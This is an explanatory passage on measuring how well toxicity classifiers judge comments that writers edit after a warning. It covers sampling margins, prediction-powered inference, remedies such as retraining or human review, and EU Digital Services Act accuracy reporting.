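The margin of error depends mostly on the number of comments. If people call 30% of 400 randomly chosen edits toxic, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or about ±4.5 percentage points. If they call 95% of 400 originals toxic, it is about ±2.1 points. If the two samples are separate, the margin on the drop from originals to edits is √(4.5² + 2.1²), or about ±5 points. Samples of this size are easily large enough to detect the 32.6-point gap in the example, but they could miss a 4-point gap. Reducing the margin for the edits to ±2 points would take about 2,000 edited comments.

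These margins assume that the comments come from different writers and that every comment was equally likely to be selected. Taking extra comments from rare score levels changes the margins. They also apply only to the whole sample. If 40 of the 400 edits are in a particular dialect, the margin for that group is about ±14 points, so a platform that wants to know whether it treats people who write in that dialect fairly has to sample more of their comments.

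With five ratings for each of 800 texts, the audit needs 4,000 ratings. The raters have to read a lot of abuse, which Pozzobon and colleagues describe as a serious risk to raters' mental health. This is a good reason not to collect more ratings than necessary.

### Correcting many scores with a few labels

A platform with 20,000 edited comments has a score for all of them and human ratings for a few hundred. It can combine the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general way to do this, and *PERRY* (2025) writes out the formula for an average:

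estimate = average prediction for all comments + average of (human label − prediction) for the rated comments.

Suppose the classifier flags 2.4% of the 20,000 comments. People rate a random 400 and call 120 of them toxic (30%), while the classifier flags 10 of those 400 (2.5%). The classifier's rate is 27.5 points too low on the rated comments, so the estimate for all 20,000 is 2.4% plus 27.5 points, or 29.9%. The method assumes nothing about how good the classifier is, but the rated comments must be a random sample of the ones in question, so labels for unedited comments cannot correct the scores of edited ones.

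Here the corrected estimate is barely more precise than the plain 30% from the sample. Its margin is still about ±4.5 points, because the classifier's flags barely predict which edited comments people will call toxic. A better judge, whose scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the human labels, could shrink the margin to about ±2.7 points, as if people had rated 1,100 comments instead of 400. *PPI++* (2023) adds a setting that controls how much weight the predictions get, and chooses it automatically from the data. If the judge's scores don't help predict the human labels, the estimate becomes the ordinary average of those labels.

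Threadsafe, a method by Yue and Vance, also uses the scores to decide which comments people should rate. It first fits a model on a small pilot sample to predict the human label from the LLM judge's score, other classifiers' scores and the comment's place in the thread. It then collects human labels in four batches, refitting the model before each one and favouring comments that affect the result most and whose predicted labels are least certain. If all comments affect the result equally, one with a 50% predicted chance of being toxic is about three and a half times as likely to be chosen as one with a 2% chance.

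The final estimate uses the human labels to correct the model's predictions, weighting each rated comment by the inverse of its chance of selection. Because the method sets those chances itself, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly wrong. Yue and Vance prove this for any weighted sum of labels. To guard against a confident but mistaken model, they also move its predictions towards 50% when it has little data and choose at least a tenth of each batch at random. These precautions would be important for edited comments, where a classifier may confidently score a polite insult as harmless.

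In simulated audits with 250 labels, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The intervals from *PPI++* contained it 89% of the time on average and only 55% in the worst case. Haiku's labels had made toxicity appear to rise with reply depth, and a thousand audit labels were typically enough to rule out that rise.

Yue and Vance designed Threadsafe to measure trends across conversations and have not tested it on edits. A before-and-after comparison is also a weighted sum, with a plus sign for each edited version and a minus sign for each original, so the proof should apply to edits too. The simpler method, *PPI++*, may be good enough, though. It did worst on trends that depend heavily on a few comments in small threads, and a comparison that counts every edit equally doesn't have that problem.

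### What could reduce the gap

A platform that finds a large gap could retrain its classifier on edited comments and their new ratings. This addresses the cause of the gap, because pairs of originals and edits show how people's ratings change when a word is removed. In the simulations of strategic behaviour described earlier, a classifier that anticipated people's changes recovered most of its lost accuracy, but none of the simulated changes could be real improvements. No published study appears to have retrained a toxicity classifier on comments edited after a warning and then asked people to rate the next round of edits.

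Retraining a classifier on politely worded insults may also make it flag polite words, which would mean more warnings for harmless writers. The new scores will not be comparable with earlier ones, so the platform needs to keep the old version. Writers may again change their wording to score low.

Hiding the score takes fewer resources. Writers who never see the score can't lower it one small change at a time, and in the Facebook study mentioned earlier, people whose comments disappeared without notice did not change their behaviour. But people whose harmless comments the classifier flags would have no way of finding out why. In the EU, a platform can keep the score secret but must disclose the decision. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) explain in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that a platform must issue a statement of reasons when it restricts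 content for being illegal or against its terms, and must disclose any use of automation.

Better evidence supports giving users reasons instead of numbers, although none of it is about toxicity scores. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that in the Reddit trial of Post Guidance, which told users which rule their draft broke, users submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number of posts still up after 72 hours rose by 5.8%. In an earlier experiment by Matias, summarised in *The Language of Approval* (2025), a short comment stating a science forum's rules raised compliance among first-time commenters by about 8 percentage points and newcomers' participation by about 70%.

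However, contempt is harder to explain than a missing question mark. A message such as "this attacks the person you are replying to" gives the writer something to fix other than a word, but it has to be true. A classifier that outputs one number can't give a reason, and an LLM can give one but may get it wrong. A message that only names the offending word will encourage the same edits as RECAST's underlining did.

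The most direct remedy is to have a person read the edited comments, and many sites could afford this. At 30 seconds each, the 976 comments that pass in the example would take about eight hours. At the rates given earlier for a single rater (59.5% of toxic comments caught, 6.5% of the rest wrongly flagged), the reader would remove about 167 of the 280 toxic comments and 45 harmless ones. This would lower the toxic share from 29% to 15%.

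A site that can't spare eight hours could rank each edited comment in the moderation queue by the toxicity score of its first draft. Editing would improve what readers see but would not let anyone avoid review. People who had really fixed their comments, or never needed to, would wait longer, so this suits sites that publish first and review afterwards. It seems the best choice for a small site, though nobody has tested it.

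### What the EU requires platforms to report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated tools. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform, one with more than 45 million users in the EU. Very large platforms must report every six months instead of once a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

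Platforms use the template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) to report three figures for each moderation system. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches. Platforms must describe how they calculated these figures and, where possible, how the figures vary between groups such as demographic categories. The first reports in this format from very large platforms cover July to December 2025. Other platforms must publish their 2026 reports by the end of February 2027.

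Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures from the first round. These figures cover every kind of content that the platforms moderate automatically, not just toxic comments.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
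| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

Facebook's accuracy of 1.00 is compatible with its recall of 0.52. If one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the system misses about half of those, it is wrong about only one item in 2,000, so its accuracy still rounds to 1.00. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless for measuring how well a system detects rare offences.

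Recall is more informative but much harder to measure, because someone has to search for violations among the items that the system passed. A platform that checks only what its system flagged or its users reported will miss many violations and overestimate its recall. Facebook's low figure may come from a more thorough search than the one behind X's 0.99. YouTube's figure would mean that its system catches 3 in every 2,000 violations, so the company probably calculated something different from the others.

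The template doesn't require separate figures for edited comments. In the example, the classifier flags 20 of the 300 edited comments that people call toxic, a recall of 7%, but this would hardly affect the published figure for all 105,000 comments. Neither Article 15 nor the template specifies whose judgement counts as correct, so a platform could complete the template by checking one classifier against another.

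Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate without human judgement of individual decisions. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter. Appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests more wrongful removals. The error rate remains unknown, though, because many people never appeal. Davy calls the accuracy figures published under Article 15 essentially meaningless so far. The new template partly addresses this criticism by naming precision and recall.

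Platforms have not reported these figures consistently. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven and Pinterest none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and those figures reveal little about how a classifier treats a minority language. Outsiders can't recalculate any of the figures, because the EU's public database of moderation decisions doesn't include the moderated content.

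Independent auditors may be able to test a platform's claims about author warnings. Zornetta (2026) regards the audits that Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires as one of the act's most significant answers to platform disclosures that nobody could verify. An auditor would need the edited comments as they were before and after editing, which a platform can provide only if it has kept both versions.
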